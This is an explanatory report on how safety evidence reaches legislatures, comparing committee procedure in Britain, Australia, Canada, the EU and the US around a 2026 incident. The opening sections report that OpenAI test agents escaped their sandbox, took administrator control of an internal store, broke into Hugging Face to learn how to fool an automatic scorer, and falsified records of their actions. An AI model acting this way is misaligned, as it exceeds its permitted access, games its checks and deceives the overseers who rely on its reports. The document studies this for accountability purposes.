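# How AI developers and researchers give safety evidence to legislatures

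## What safety evidence is and why legislatures need it from others

Safety evidence is information about whether an AI system can cause serious harm and whether its safeguards work. It includes test results, accounts of accidents and testimony from people who build the systems. Legislatures writing laws on advanced AI need this information but produce almost none of it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of it and would also be subject to the laws. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

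An incident in July 2026 shows how far this dependence goes. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models set up to use software tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Even OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

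### What committees do, and what reaches them

Legislatures do most of their detailed work in committees, groups of members that each cover a field. A committee may hold an inquiry, in which it chooses a subject, gathers documents and witnesses, and usually publishes its findings. It may also scrutinise a bill (a proposed law), which its members can amend, pass or reject. In Britain, select committees inquire into subjects, usually with no bill before them, while bill committees go through proposed laws line by line. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records one inquiry session, in which members of both Houses questioned the minister for AI.

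In California a single committee both considers bills and holds informational hearings, and it gives witnesses more time at the informational hearings. When the Assembly's privacy committee met on 21 April 2026, it had 24 bills on its agenda, and the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses for and two against each bill, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). At the June session in the same CalMatters series, each witness had two minutes, which is enough to state a position on a bill but hardly enough to explain a test result. On 10 August the committee held a joint informational hearing with another committee on AI and cybersecurity, with no bill before it. The agenda, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*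 (2026), set aside 50 minutes for Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

A committee receives evidence in two forms. Written evidence is a document that someone sends to the committee and the committee accepts. Australians call it a submission, Canadians a brief and Americans written testimony. Oral evidence consists of a witness's answers in a recorded session.

Lobbying differs from giving evidence, although the same people may do both with the same facts. A lobbyist approaches individual legislators, in private or by open letter, and asks them to act. *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, a letter from the American advocacy group Public Citizen, is an example. No committee had asked for it, and no legislator could question its authors on the record.

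Reports that the law requires companies to send to a public authority are a separate category. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes both as confidential. The act, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts the reports from the state's public records law and lets officials pass them to the Legislature after weighing trade secrets and security. A company can therefore comply fully without legislators seeing its reports.

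### The kinds of safety evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. Developers hold most of the results, and they run cyber tests with safeguards off because a refusal would not show whether the model could have done the task. A success is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a different prompt or a larger computing budget might have changed the outcome. Scores can also overstate ability. OpenAI's agents were given ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the test's makers that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, so a model that passes on one of those has cheated.

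**Safeguard tests** check whether a model's refusals, the filters around it and the monitoring of its use withstand attempts to get past them. Outsiders can attack a released model, but the developer has the records of what its filters and monitors caught. These tests can show that known attacks fail, but not that all attacks will. The results also don't apply to models running without the safeguards. According to the CalMatters transcript of the August hearing, Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, said the protections on the company's public models would have blocked three break-ins that its own agents had carried out during testing.

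**Incident reports** describe failures that nobody planned, so they carry weight with people who regard laboratory results as contrived. The developer has logs of the incident, and the victim may also have some. The great weakness of these reports is that they cover only what somebody noticed. Anthropic found its three cases when it went back through 141,000 of its own test logs after the OpenAI disclosure. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on how hard companies look.

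**System cards** describe a model's tests, safeguards and known risks at release, while risk reports give a developer's wider assessment of the dangers from its models. Anyone can read a published card, but the developer decides what goes into it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 53, which requires publications of this kind, that the bill set no particular standards for them. Even so, a card puts a company's claims on record. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group used OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex to allege that the company had breached SB 53, which OpenAI disputes. Members of Congress later raised what appears to be the decision behind this allegation. OpenAI had rated a model high-risk for cybersecurity but left out certain safeguards on the ground that the model could not act autonomously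 for long, while acknowledging that it lacked robust tests of that ability. Outsiders could find this argument in the published report but could not check from it whether the argument was sound.

**Outside evaluations** come from organisations that did not build the model, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that depends on companies giving it models voluntarily. These organisations can contradict a developer or find what it missed, but they can examine only the model versions and data that the developer opens to them, and only on the dates it allows.

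**Staff testimony** is the best source on how decisions were made, including who saw a warning and who chose to carry on. Employees whom a company sends to a hearing speak for the company, and former employees know only what they saw before they left. Neither group can establish from memory how a model behaves in general. John Lindsay, who works on security engagement at OpenAI, told the August hearing in general terms that the power of current systems to automate an attack did not mean that a model "independently chooses a target". But OpenAI later said that its agents had worked out that Hugging Face might hold useful material, and that nobody had told them to go there.

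### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest chronology. The earliest public accounts were two shorter documents from July: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's first statement (2026), which the company updated several times.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for one another in an internal software store and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team observes both around 26 May |
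| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | OpenAI responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the agents' message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the software store | OpenAI takes the store offline; the leaders in charge of incident response are unaware of the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber tests | OpenAI |
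| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, having told law enforcement | The public learns that an AI agent did it, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company knows of the link |
| 19–20 July | An alert inside OpenAI leads to stolen credentials that match the Hugging Face case | Both companies |
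| 21 July | OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible | The public and legislators |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message board at a security conference | The public |

Part of the gap was inside the company. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but more than a week later the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not heard of it. If a committee had questioned those leaders on 6 July, they could not have mentioned it, even if they had answered honestly.

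Hugging Face had the opposite difficulty. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions on its own systems and could reconstruct the attack, but wrote that it did not know which model was behind it. The companies connected the two cases only by comparing records. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

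OpenAI issued its statement of 21 July promptly once it knew, apparently without being forced to, but the statement was incomplete. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and followed the warnings of May and June. Within days, Reuters cited unnamed people as saying that OpenAI had failed to notice for a week, according to a 31 July letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). OpenAI's own chronology confirmed this in late August.

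### What the August reports opened up

Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's 37-page report covers the period from May to the clean-up, including the missed warnings, and the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI chose what to include from its own records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found the report less technical than Hugging Face's July post-mortem, which included code and system records, and noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents.

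The second report, 91 pages long, is by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. They read about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the raw text of the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. No legislator has seen this material. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. They also reported that the agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, which fills part of the gap that Forlini noted.

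The most useful finding by Wijk and colleagues corrected the public account of the models' motive. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The researchers concluded from the transcripts that the agents could already generate the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Members of Congress had already repeated OpenAI's account in a letter to the company. The correction matters to lawmakers because hundreds of agents working together to defeat the check on their own conduct is a different risk from a model stealing answers.

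That report has important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information. The report did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise or the company's handling of the incident. The researchers could not run the unreleased model that did most of the damage. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, for much of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They disclose these limits, and their counts look solid for the days they cover. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what its managers knew in May and June. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

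### What legislators still could not see

On 10 August, 29 members of the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI the letter that repeated the earlier version of the motive. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published the letter, which contained 23 questions and a request for the logs. The members asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its permitted limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. OpenAI could decline to answer, because such a letter is not a subpoena, which is a legally enforceable order to appear or hand over documents. Nor is it committee evidence. Mission Local later reported that members' demands for key records had achieved little.

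The reporting law, SB 53, did not help either. At the California hearing that same day, a state emergency official told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In July, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) had explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the break-in probably would not qualify. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. They wrote that public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

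Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. These were small trials aimed at the scoring program and, as far as they could see, not at people. It is arguable whether that counts as deceiving the developer, and the law also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. But the facts needed to argue the question were in OpenAI's files when the state official gave his answer, and they became public 16 days later. Arnold and Llerena seem right to object that a duty to report should produce such facts, whereas this one applies only after someone has established them.

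British legislators were in no better position. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Testing released models more thoroughly would not have given legislators in either country the evidence they lacked, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used.

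There are four main views on where legislatures should get safety evidence: from developers who volunteer it, from developers required to answer questions in public, from outside researchers and former staff, or from official scientific advisers who assess it before legislators use it. Most people in the debate combine these views. They disagree about how far commercial incentives distort what companies disclose, whether disclosure rules reveal conflicts of interest, how strong evidence must be to justify a law, and whether evidence affects laws at all.

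## How evidence is given to parliaments in Britain, Australia, Canada and the EU

A committee's rules determine what form safety evidence takes, who can read it and how far the law protects the person who gives it. In Britain, the evidence usually goes to a select committee of the House of Commons. The House of Commons (2022) describes the procedure in guidance last updated that June, and UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee* covers both Houses more briefly.

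### A written submission, from call to reply

An inquiry starts with terms of reference, the list of questions the committee intends to answer. The committee publishes them in a call for evidence with a deadline, and it may also write to people whose views it particularly wants. Anyone can respond, and nobody has to answer every question. For example, submissions to the Business and Trade Committee's recent inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, closed on 3 April 2026. A catalogue entry, UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026), dates the inquiry from 10 March, so contributors had a little over three weeks.

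A developer that wants to tell such a committee about a test of its safeguards must send a single Word file or other editable document of less than 25 megabytes. The Commons online portal does not accept PDFs, and uploading a document keeps its charts but removes much of the formatting around them. The Commons asks for numbered paragraphs, plain English and brevity. Its guidance sets no fixed length, but many calls for evidence include a word limit.

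A developer cannot submit its system card as evidence, because a submission must be original and previously unpublished, but it can cite or attach the card. This makes technical evidence easier to miss, since members read the author's summary first and somebody has to open the attachment to find what the summary leaves out. The rule also makes a company answerable to Parliament for the claims it restates, because deliberately misleading a committee is a contempt of the House, an offence against Parliament.

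The committee then decides whether to accept the document as evidence. It can refuse a submission that is very long, offensive or defamatory, or accept it and publish only part. Accepted submissions get a reference number. For example, OpenAI's written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models is numbered LLM0113 (OpenAI, 2024). It opens with the company's experience of "studying and advancing AI safety".

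Committees publish most of the written evidence they accept and normally keep it online permanently. An author who wants to publish the same text elsewhere needs permission, must wait until the committee has published it, and may be legally responsible for the other copy. Researchers with an urgent finding therefore have a reason to publish it first and send the committee a new document that cites it.

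An employee who disagreed with the developer's account could write separately and ask for anonymity or confidentiality. If the committee grants anonymity, it publishes the evidence without the name. Readers may still identify the employee if only a dozen people worked on a test, and UK Parliament warns that anonymity is "not failsafe". If the committee grants confidentiality, members read the evidence in private and publish neither the text nor the name. The committee can refuse either request, so it is safer to ask before sending anything that could put the employee at risk. Companies can also ask for confidentiality to protect trade secrets. But committees generally base their reports on public evidence, so members may ask a question because of a confidential test result and still not cite it in support of a recommendation.

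The committee usually finishes by publishing a report that cites the evidence it used. The government should reply within two months, but it does not have to accept any recommendation. This process can be slow. The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its AI inquiry in July 2025 and closed its call for evidence that September, according to a later UK Parliament transcript. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, appeared on 14 September 2026, after more than 70 submissions and ten oral sessions. By then the written evidence was about a year old, and the committee acknowledged many high-profile developments since it stopped taking evidence. The government replied in November without committing to the AI bill or the statutory oversight body that the committee wanted, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

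Committees publish government replies to their reports and can answer them. When the government responded to a Lords report on AI and copyright in May 2026, Baroness Keeley, chair of the Communications and Digital Committee, objected that voluntary "best practice" would not make developers open about their training data (*Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*).

A committee can also send questions directly to companies. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, Hillier (2025), chair of the Treasury Committee, wrote to six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta and OpenAI. She gave them two weeks to reply and said she would publish their answers. Five of the letters contained almost identical lists of twelve questions, including how the firm checked its models' outputs and what it had done about the risk that AI-driven trading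 would cause volatile markets. In these questions she asked for descriptions and opinions but not for test results, incident logs or any other existing documents, so a company could answer all twelve without consulting its records.

### Oral evidence

Committees choose their own witnesses, often after reading the submissions. They may invite someone whose submission looked promising, or someone who can address a point that no submission covered. An invited organisation usually decides whom to send, although the committee can ask for a named person. This choice matters a good deal when the organisation is a large developer, because a head of public policy can explain the company's position but may know little about why an engineer stopped a test or let it continue.

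A few days before the session, committee staff brief each witness and say informally what members are likely to ask. They also write a background paper for the members, sometimes with suggested questions, as UK Parliament's *Witnesses and oral evidence* explains. Members can depart from the paper and ask about subjects the witness was not told to expect.

Sessions are normally public and last up to two hours. Witnesses show no slides and seldom make an opening statement. On 16 June 2026 the Business and Trade Committee gave its first panel of four witnesses 40 minutes, or ten minutes each, including questions. That is more than the two minutes that witnesses on bills received in California, but still little time to explain a test's method.

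A witness can tell the chair that a question is unfair, ask for time to think, or offer to reply in writing. Replying in writing is useful for technical questions, because a witness who guesses at a figure may mislead the committee. It also spares the witness an immediate follow-up question. The committee treats the reply as written evidence and usually publishes it.

Parliament publishes the transcript within days, as it did on the 19th for the June session. A witness who finds a mistake sends a separate note, which the committee adds as a footnote or a further document, so readers can compare the correction with the original answer.

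Some companies prefer to give evidence in writing. Tech Monitor reported that OpenAI and Google had declined to appear before the Commons science committee to discuss AI and copyright, and that the committee then asked them for written submissions. The committee got the companies' positions this way but could not question them in public.

### The power to send for persons, papers and records

Almost every select committee has the power to "send for persons, papers and records", which means it can order people to attend and hand over documents. Committees rarely use this power, but news reports often blur the difference between an order and a request. For example, LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* covers the hearing that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (BIST Committee) planned for October 2026. The article opens by reporting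 that MPs had "summoned" the companies, but its next sentence describes an invitation.

White of the Institute for Government explains that the power applies to people in the UK, but not to the Crown or to members of either House. Ministers are nearly always members of one of the Houses, so they attend by convention.

A Commons committee can do little about a witness who refuses to attend, as the case of Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, shows. In March 2018 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee invited him to give evidence on "fake news", and it later formally ordered him to attend. He refused. On 7 June the committee asked the House to order him to appear, and its chair said he believed this was the first motion of its kind since 1920, according to the debate in Parallel Parliament (2018). The House agreed, but Cummings still did not attend. The Privileges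 Committee, which deals with offences against the House, found him in contempt in March 2019. The House voted to admonish him in April, less than four months before he became the prime minister's chief political adviser.

The House of Commons still claims a power to fine and imprison. It last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, argues that human rights principles would now require legislation before the House could do either. *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* (2022) describes a draft bill for this purpose. Under the bill, ignoring a summons without reasonable excuse would be a crime punishable by up to six months in prison, but giving an unsatisfactory answer would not be a crime.

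Evans (2021), a former Commons clerk, supported an earlier version of the plan in *Will they come when you do call for them?* and also set out the objections to it. The legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg did not want juries deciding whether a committee had a proper reason for its summons, which he considered a political question. The barrister Alex Horne thought committees would do better to question ministers and government agencies. Evans replied that legislatures with similar powers, including those of Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, Scotland and Wales, had not begun to bully witnesses. He took the lack of cases there as a sign that the threat alone was enough. He may be right, but there would be equally few cases if witnesses attended mainly to avoid bad publicity.

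Publicity certainly puts some pressure on companies in Britain. Jones and Ludlam report in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* that no government since 2022 has taken the reform forward, yet they advise companies to attend. A refusal makes news, while a competent appearance often goes unnoticed. The retailers Philip Green and Mike Ashley both resisted committees and then gave way. But a company can attend and still provide very little. In January 2025 Liam Byrne, who also chairs the BIST Committee, told a representative of the fashion company Shein that her reluctance to answer basic questions had "bordered on contempt". Publicity is probably even less effective at obtaining documents, because viewers can see that a witness is absent but not which logs a company has withheld.

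### Witnesses outside the country

Even a properly enforceable summons would not reach witnesses outside the UK. In 2018 the Commons committee pursuing Cummings repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, to give evidence, but it had no means of making him come from California. He ignored the requests, and in November the members left an empty chair for him, as the BBC's *Why Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg shouldn't be scared of men in tights* recounts.

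The committee had more success with an American businessman named Kramer, whose presence in Britain gave it an opportunity it never had with Zuckerberg. Kramer's company was in a legal dispute with Facebook, and he was in London that month with internal Facebook documents. He gave them to the committee, although a US court had barred his company from publishing them. The BBC article includes a claim that somebody had told him he risked a fine or even prison. The Hansard Society found it inconceivable that any parliamentary official had permission to make such a threat.

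Public inquiries have stronger powers than committees, but they too cannot compel witnesses who live abroad. Ministers set up these inquiries to investigate particular events, and under the Inquiries Act 2005 the chair can require people to give evidence or face a fine or imprisonment. During the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing, police arrested a reluctant witness at the airport and took him to the hearing. But Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former chief lawyer, declined to give oral evidence to the inquiry into its faulty accounting software, and the inquiry's chair concluded that he could not compel her because she lived in Australia. Jones and Ludlam describe both cases.

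Most senior staff of the frontier developers live in the United States. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London. A committee could summon staff from the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, but those staff might not have access to the logs or decisions the committee wanted to examine.

### Privilege, oaths and retaliation

Under parliamentary privilege, nobody can sue or prosecute a witness on the basis of formal evidence to a committee. The privilege rests on Article IX of the Bill of Rights 1689, which bars the courts from questioning what happens in Parliament. It gives an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement strong protection in a British court. It does not cover a copy of the evidence that the employee gives to a newspaper before the committee publishes it. It also does not bind courts in California, where a developer might sue.

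A committee can put witnesses on oath, and a witness who then lies commits perjury under Acts of 1871 and 1911. Committees seldom do this, and Evans writes that nobody has ever been prosecuted for the offence. He also doubts that anyone could be, because a court would have to examine what the witness told Parliament, and Article IX appears to forbid that.

Lying when not under oath is still a contempt, but the penalty is mild and may come late. In 2012 a Commons committee said it believed witnesses from News International had lied during a 2009–10 inquiry into phone hacking at the company's newspapers. After delays for court cases and an election, the Privileges Committee found in 2016 that two of the three accused witnesses had deliberately misled the earlier committee, and the House admonished them.

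Britain's law protecting parliamentary witnesses from retaliation began with evidence about safety at work. In 1891 John Hood, a stationmaster, told a select committee about the long hours of railway staff, and the Cambrian Railways dismissed him. The House of Commons admonished the company's directors, and Parliament passed the Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892. The Act makes it a crime to threaten or punish someone for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee, unless the witness gave it in bad faith. A court can also order compensation for the witness.

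According to Evans, nobody has ever invoked the Act. Punishing a witness is also a contempt of Parliament, but he considers that protection vague and the penalties unclear when the offender is not a member. An AI researcher who lost a job after a hearing would have to show that the evidence was the reason, and might be dealing with a parent company abroad. The law gives researchers in this position a reasonable claim, but probably not enough confidence to testify without legal advice.

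### How evidence reaches a bill in Britain

Select committees mostly produce recommendations, which ministers can reject. Evidence on a proposed law usually goes to a public bill committee, which the Commons forms for one bill and dissolves afterwards. It starts work once MPs have approved the bill in principle at second reading. If the government introduced the bill in the Commons, the committee normally hears witnesses for a few sittings before examining the bill line by line. Anyone can send written evidence, but the committee can't consider it if it arrives after the committee has finished, which is sometimes ahead of schedule.

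The members who hear this evidence can propose amendments within days. But the government normally has a majority on the committee, which includes the minister responsible for the bill. Ministers have also settled most of the policy by this stage, so a witness has a better chance of correcting a definition or a threshold than of changing the bill's purpose.

Evidence can have more influence on a draft bill, which ministers publish before introducing the final version. In pre-legislative scrutiny, a committee takes evidence on the draft and recommends changes. It often has members from both Houses. The joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill did this in 2021 and heard from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer asked for a similar committee on a future AI bill and recalled serving on the one that examined what became the Communications Act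 2003 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The House of Lords considers most bills without calling witnesses. Any peer can propose amendments, so outside experts send briefings to individual peers, but these briefings generally lack the privilege that covers evidence to a committee. Occasionally the Lords sends a bill to a select committee, as it did with the assisted dying bill in 2025. Lords select committees otherwise run inquiries much as Commons committees do, although the Lords guide for witnesses includes a stage for declaring interests. The Lords gave its select committees the power to send for persons, papers and records only in 2008, according to Christopher Johnson, a Lords official, in a UK Parliament transcript.

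Parliament has not yet used any of these procedures on a government bill on frontier AI, because ministers have not introduced one. The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which an individual peer proposed, would create a dedicated regulator. MPs gathered developers' views on that bill during an inquiry into banks and insurers, when Hillier wrote to the technology companies to ask how it would affect them.

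### Australia

Australian committees invite submissions on terms of reference, and authors should not publish their submissions before the committee does. The most useful difference for someone with safety evidence is that the Senate regularly refers bills to its standing committees, which call for submissions and can hold public hearings on the text. A researcher can therefore point out that a clause would miss a particular kind of incident while senators are still considering the bill.

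Australia has also set out its parliament's powers in a statute, the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987. Either House can imprison a person for up to six months for an offence against it. As passed, the Act also allowed fines of up to 5,000 Australian dollars for a person and 25,000 for a company. A House that imprisons someone must state the particulars of the offence, which lets a court check whether the conduct could amount to an offence. British opponents of reform have worried about judges taking on this kind of role.

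The same Act makes it a crime to threaten or bribe a witness, or to penalise one for giving evidence. This protection is more modern than the British Act of 1892, and it expressly sets a higher maximum fine for companies than for individuals. That maximum is 25,000 dollars, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. A possible prison sentence is a more serious deterrent for a manager, but only if the manager is in Australia.

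### Canada

Committees of Canada's House of Commons distribute written briefs to members in both English and French, so a long or late brief may still be in translation when members start questioning witnesses.

Most Canadian bills go to a standing committee after second reading, and the committee usually hears witnesses before it votes on individual clauses. Its members may already know the subject from the committee's earlier inquiries, whereas a new British bill committee has held none. In 2023, the Canadian Commons industry committee began hearing evidence on a bill that contained the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

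Canadian committees can issue a summons themselves. If the witness ignores it, the committee reports the matter to the House, which can order the person to appear. In a 1996 House of Commons debate, one MP called the power to send for people and papers central to the work of the House and its committees. The House enforced this power in April 2024, when it called a government contractor, Kristian Firth, to the bar of the chamber. The Speaker reprimanded him for failing to answer a committee's questions, and MPs then questioned him.

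Canadian committees also cannot enforce a summons abroad. In 2019 the Commons ethics committee summoned Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, to a hearing in Ottawa, and neither came. Canada's Criminal Code treats a hearing before a committee authorised to take evidence on oath as a judicial proceeding. Lying under oath at one can therefore be perjury, and threatening someone to stop them testifying can be obstruction of justice.

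### The European Parliament

Most EU laws must start as a proposal from the European Commission, so companies and researchers can first give evidence in the Commission's consultations, before the Parliament has a text. Once the proposal arrives, a parliamentary committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft amendments and lead the negotiations, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs. For the AI Act, two committees shared the lead and each appointed a rapporteur, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache.

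The committee may hold a public hearing with invited experts, whose names usually come from the political groups. But the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs do much of the detailed work in private meetings, where they negotiate compromises. An expert who persuades the rapporteur's staff that a definition is faulty may have more influence than one who speaks at the hearing. Rapporteurs must publish their meetings with lobbyists, and the EU keeps a Transparency Register of interest groups, but neither provides a transcript of what was said. A UK parliamentary committee would publish a developer's submission, whereas a technical paper that the developer gives to a rapporteur may never become public.

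The European Parliament has no general power to compel private witnesses. It can set up a temporary committee of inquiry into suspected breaches or bad administration of EU law, but even that committee cannot punish a company that stays away. The Parliament can deny access to its buildings, and in February 2024 it withdrew the entry badges of Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined to take part in its work on warehouse conditions. Witnesses also lack the privilege they would have at Westminster, because the immunity in the EU treaties protects members of the Parliament but not the people they invite.

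Zuckerberg agreed to appear before the European Parliament in 2018 while refusing to appear before the House of Commons, as the New Statesman noted at the time. The leaders of the political groups asked all their questions before he answered any, so he could choose which ones to spend his remaining time on.

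## How evidence is given to Congress, state legislatures and city councils

Congress can order most senior staff of the frontier developers to testify because they live in the United States, but it seldom does. Witnesses usually come by invitation and speak without taking an oath, and committee staff gather much of their information in private.

### A congressional hearing, from invitation to transcript

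A committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and on what subject. House committees must normally give a week's public notice. Witnesses can testify only if invited, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide to arranging witnesses written by Congress's nonpartisan research staff at the Congressional Research Service. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them. The chair then sends each witness a letter with the hearing's purpose, date and place and any limit on speaking time.

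After negotiation, the majority party usually invites some witnesses the minority wants. If it refuses, minority members in the House have the right to call their own witnesses on at least one day of the hearing, if most of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. They rarely use this right, which the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes as a "backstop". The chair still chooses the date and can limit testimony to the announced subject. A researcher who disputes a developer's safety claims therefore needs only one party's support to testify, but may then look like that party's witness.

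The House also expects witnesses to appear in person. Under the regulations for 2025–26, a private witness can testify remotely only in cases of extreme hardship or other exceptional circumstances, and only with the majority leader's written approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). A researcher based in London would probably have to fly to Washington to testify.

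Senate rules require witnesses to submit written testimony at least a day before the hearing, and committees typically ask for it 24 to 72 hours ahead. Committees seldom limit its length, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide on testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). House committees set their own deadlines, and some can exclude a witness who misses them. Private witnesses before the House must also disclose certain funding and interests. Witnesses can submit charts and research papers, which the committee may print with the hearing. A developer could therefore put an entire system card on the record. In Britain, the rule against previously published submissions prevents this.

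At the hearing, each witness summarises their written statement, usually in about five minutes. House rules then allow each member five minutes to question each witness, although members often use a single five-minute turn for the whole panel. Questioning alternates between the parties. Senate rules set no time limit, but several Senate committees also use five minutes. This format suits broad questions better than technical ones. For example, a member who asks a developer why it resumed a cyber test after a warning may run out of time before asking a follow-up question, and the next member may change the subject.

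A House committee can extend questioning by giving selected members up to an hour with a witness, or by letting its staff question the witness for up to an hour in total, with equal time for each party (Congressional Research Service, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, 2025). Thirty minutes with one well-prepared staff member would probably reveal more about a safety test than six members' turns, but members would have to give up time on camera.

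After a hearing, members often send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee may print the answers. Because the answers are written, a company's lawyers have time to edit them.

The Senate must put a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days. House committees usually publish their transcripts, though they don't have to. Speakers can make only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to House transcripts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015).

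### Submitting evidence without an invitation

Someone who is not a witness can ask a committee to include a statement in the hearing record. The Senate Finance Committee, for example, accepts statements of up to ten pages until two weeks after a hearing. A member can also ask to add a letter to the record. Committees decide what to print, and nobody questions the author. A statement that arrives after the hearing cannot affect what members ask the witnesses.

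Meeting committee staff before a hearing may be more useful than testifying. Staff often draft members' questions, so a researcher who finds that a developer's test results don't match its public claims can suggest a question for the company to answer on the record. Committee staff specialise in the committee's subjects. Aides in a member's own office cover many fields and may have less time for technical detail, but they pay attention to people from the member's district.

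Anyone can also write to members, as Public Citizen did after the Hugging Face break-in. The sender doesn't have to wait for a hearing and can publish the letter immediately. But members don't have to reply, and the letter enters a hearing record only if a committee puts it there.

### Oaths, false statements and obstruction

Committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on bills but do so more often in investigations. A witness who wilfully lies under oath about something material commits perjury, but only if enough committee members are present at the time. The number required is normally two for a House committee and one for a Senate committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026).

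Lying to a congressional committee can be a federal crime even when the speaker is not under oath. Under the false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, a person who deliberately gives false information in a committee's investigation or review faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The Congressional Research Service reads the law as covering interviews with committee staff as well as hearings. The law may not cover a conversation with one member's aide when no committee inquiry is under way.

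Neither law requires witnesses to volunteer everything they know. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, because the questioner can ask a follow-up question. If a witness had repeated OpenAI's accurate but incomplete July 2026 statement to a committee, a member who had not heard about the earlier warnings would have had little reason to ask a follow-up question.

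The law on obstruction also makes it a crime to corruptly conceal, alter or destroy documents to obstruct a committee's inquiry. This could apply to a developer that deleted its agents' logs to keep them from an investigating committee. Routine deletion before any inquiry had started would probably be lawful under this statute.

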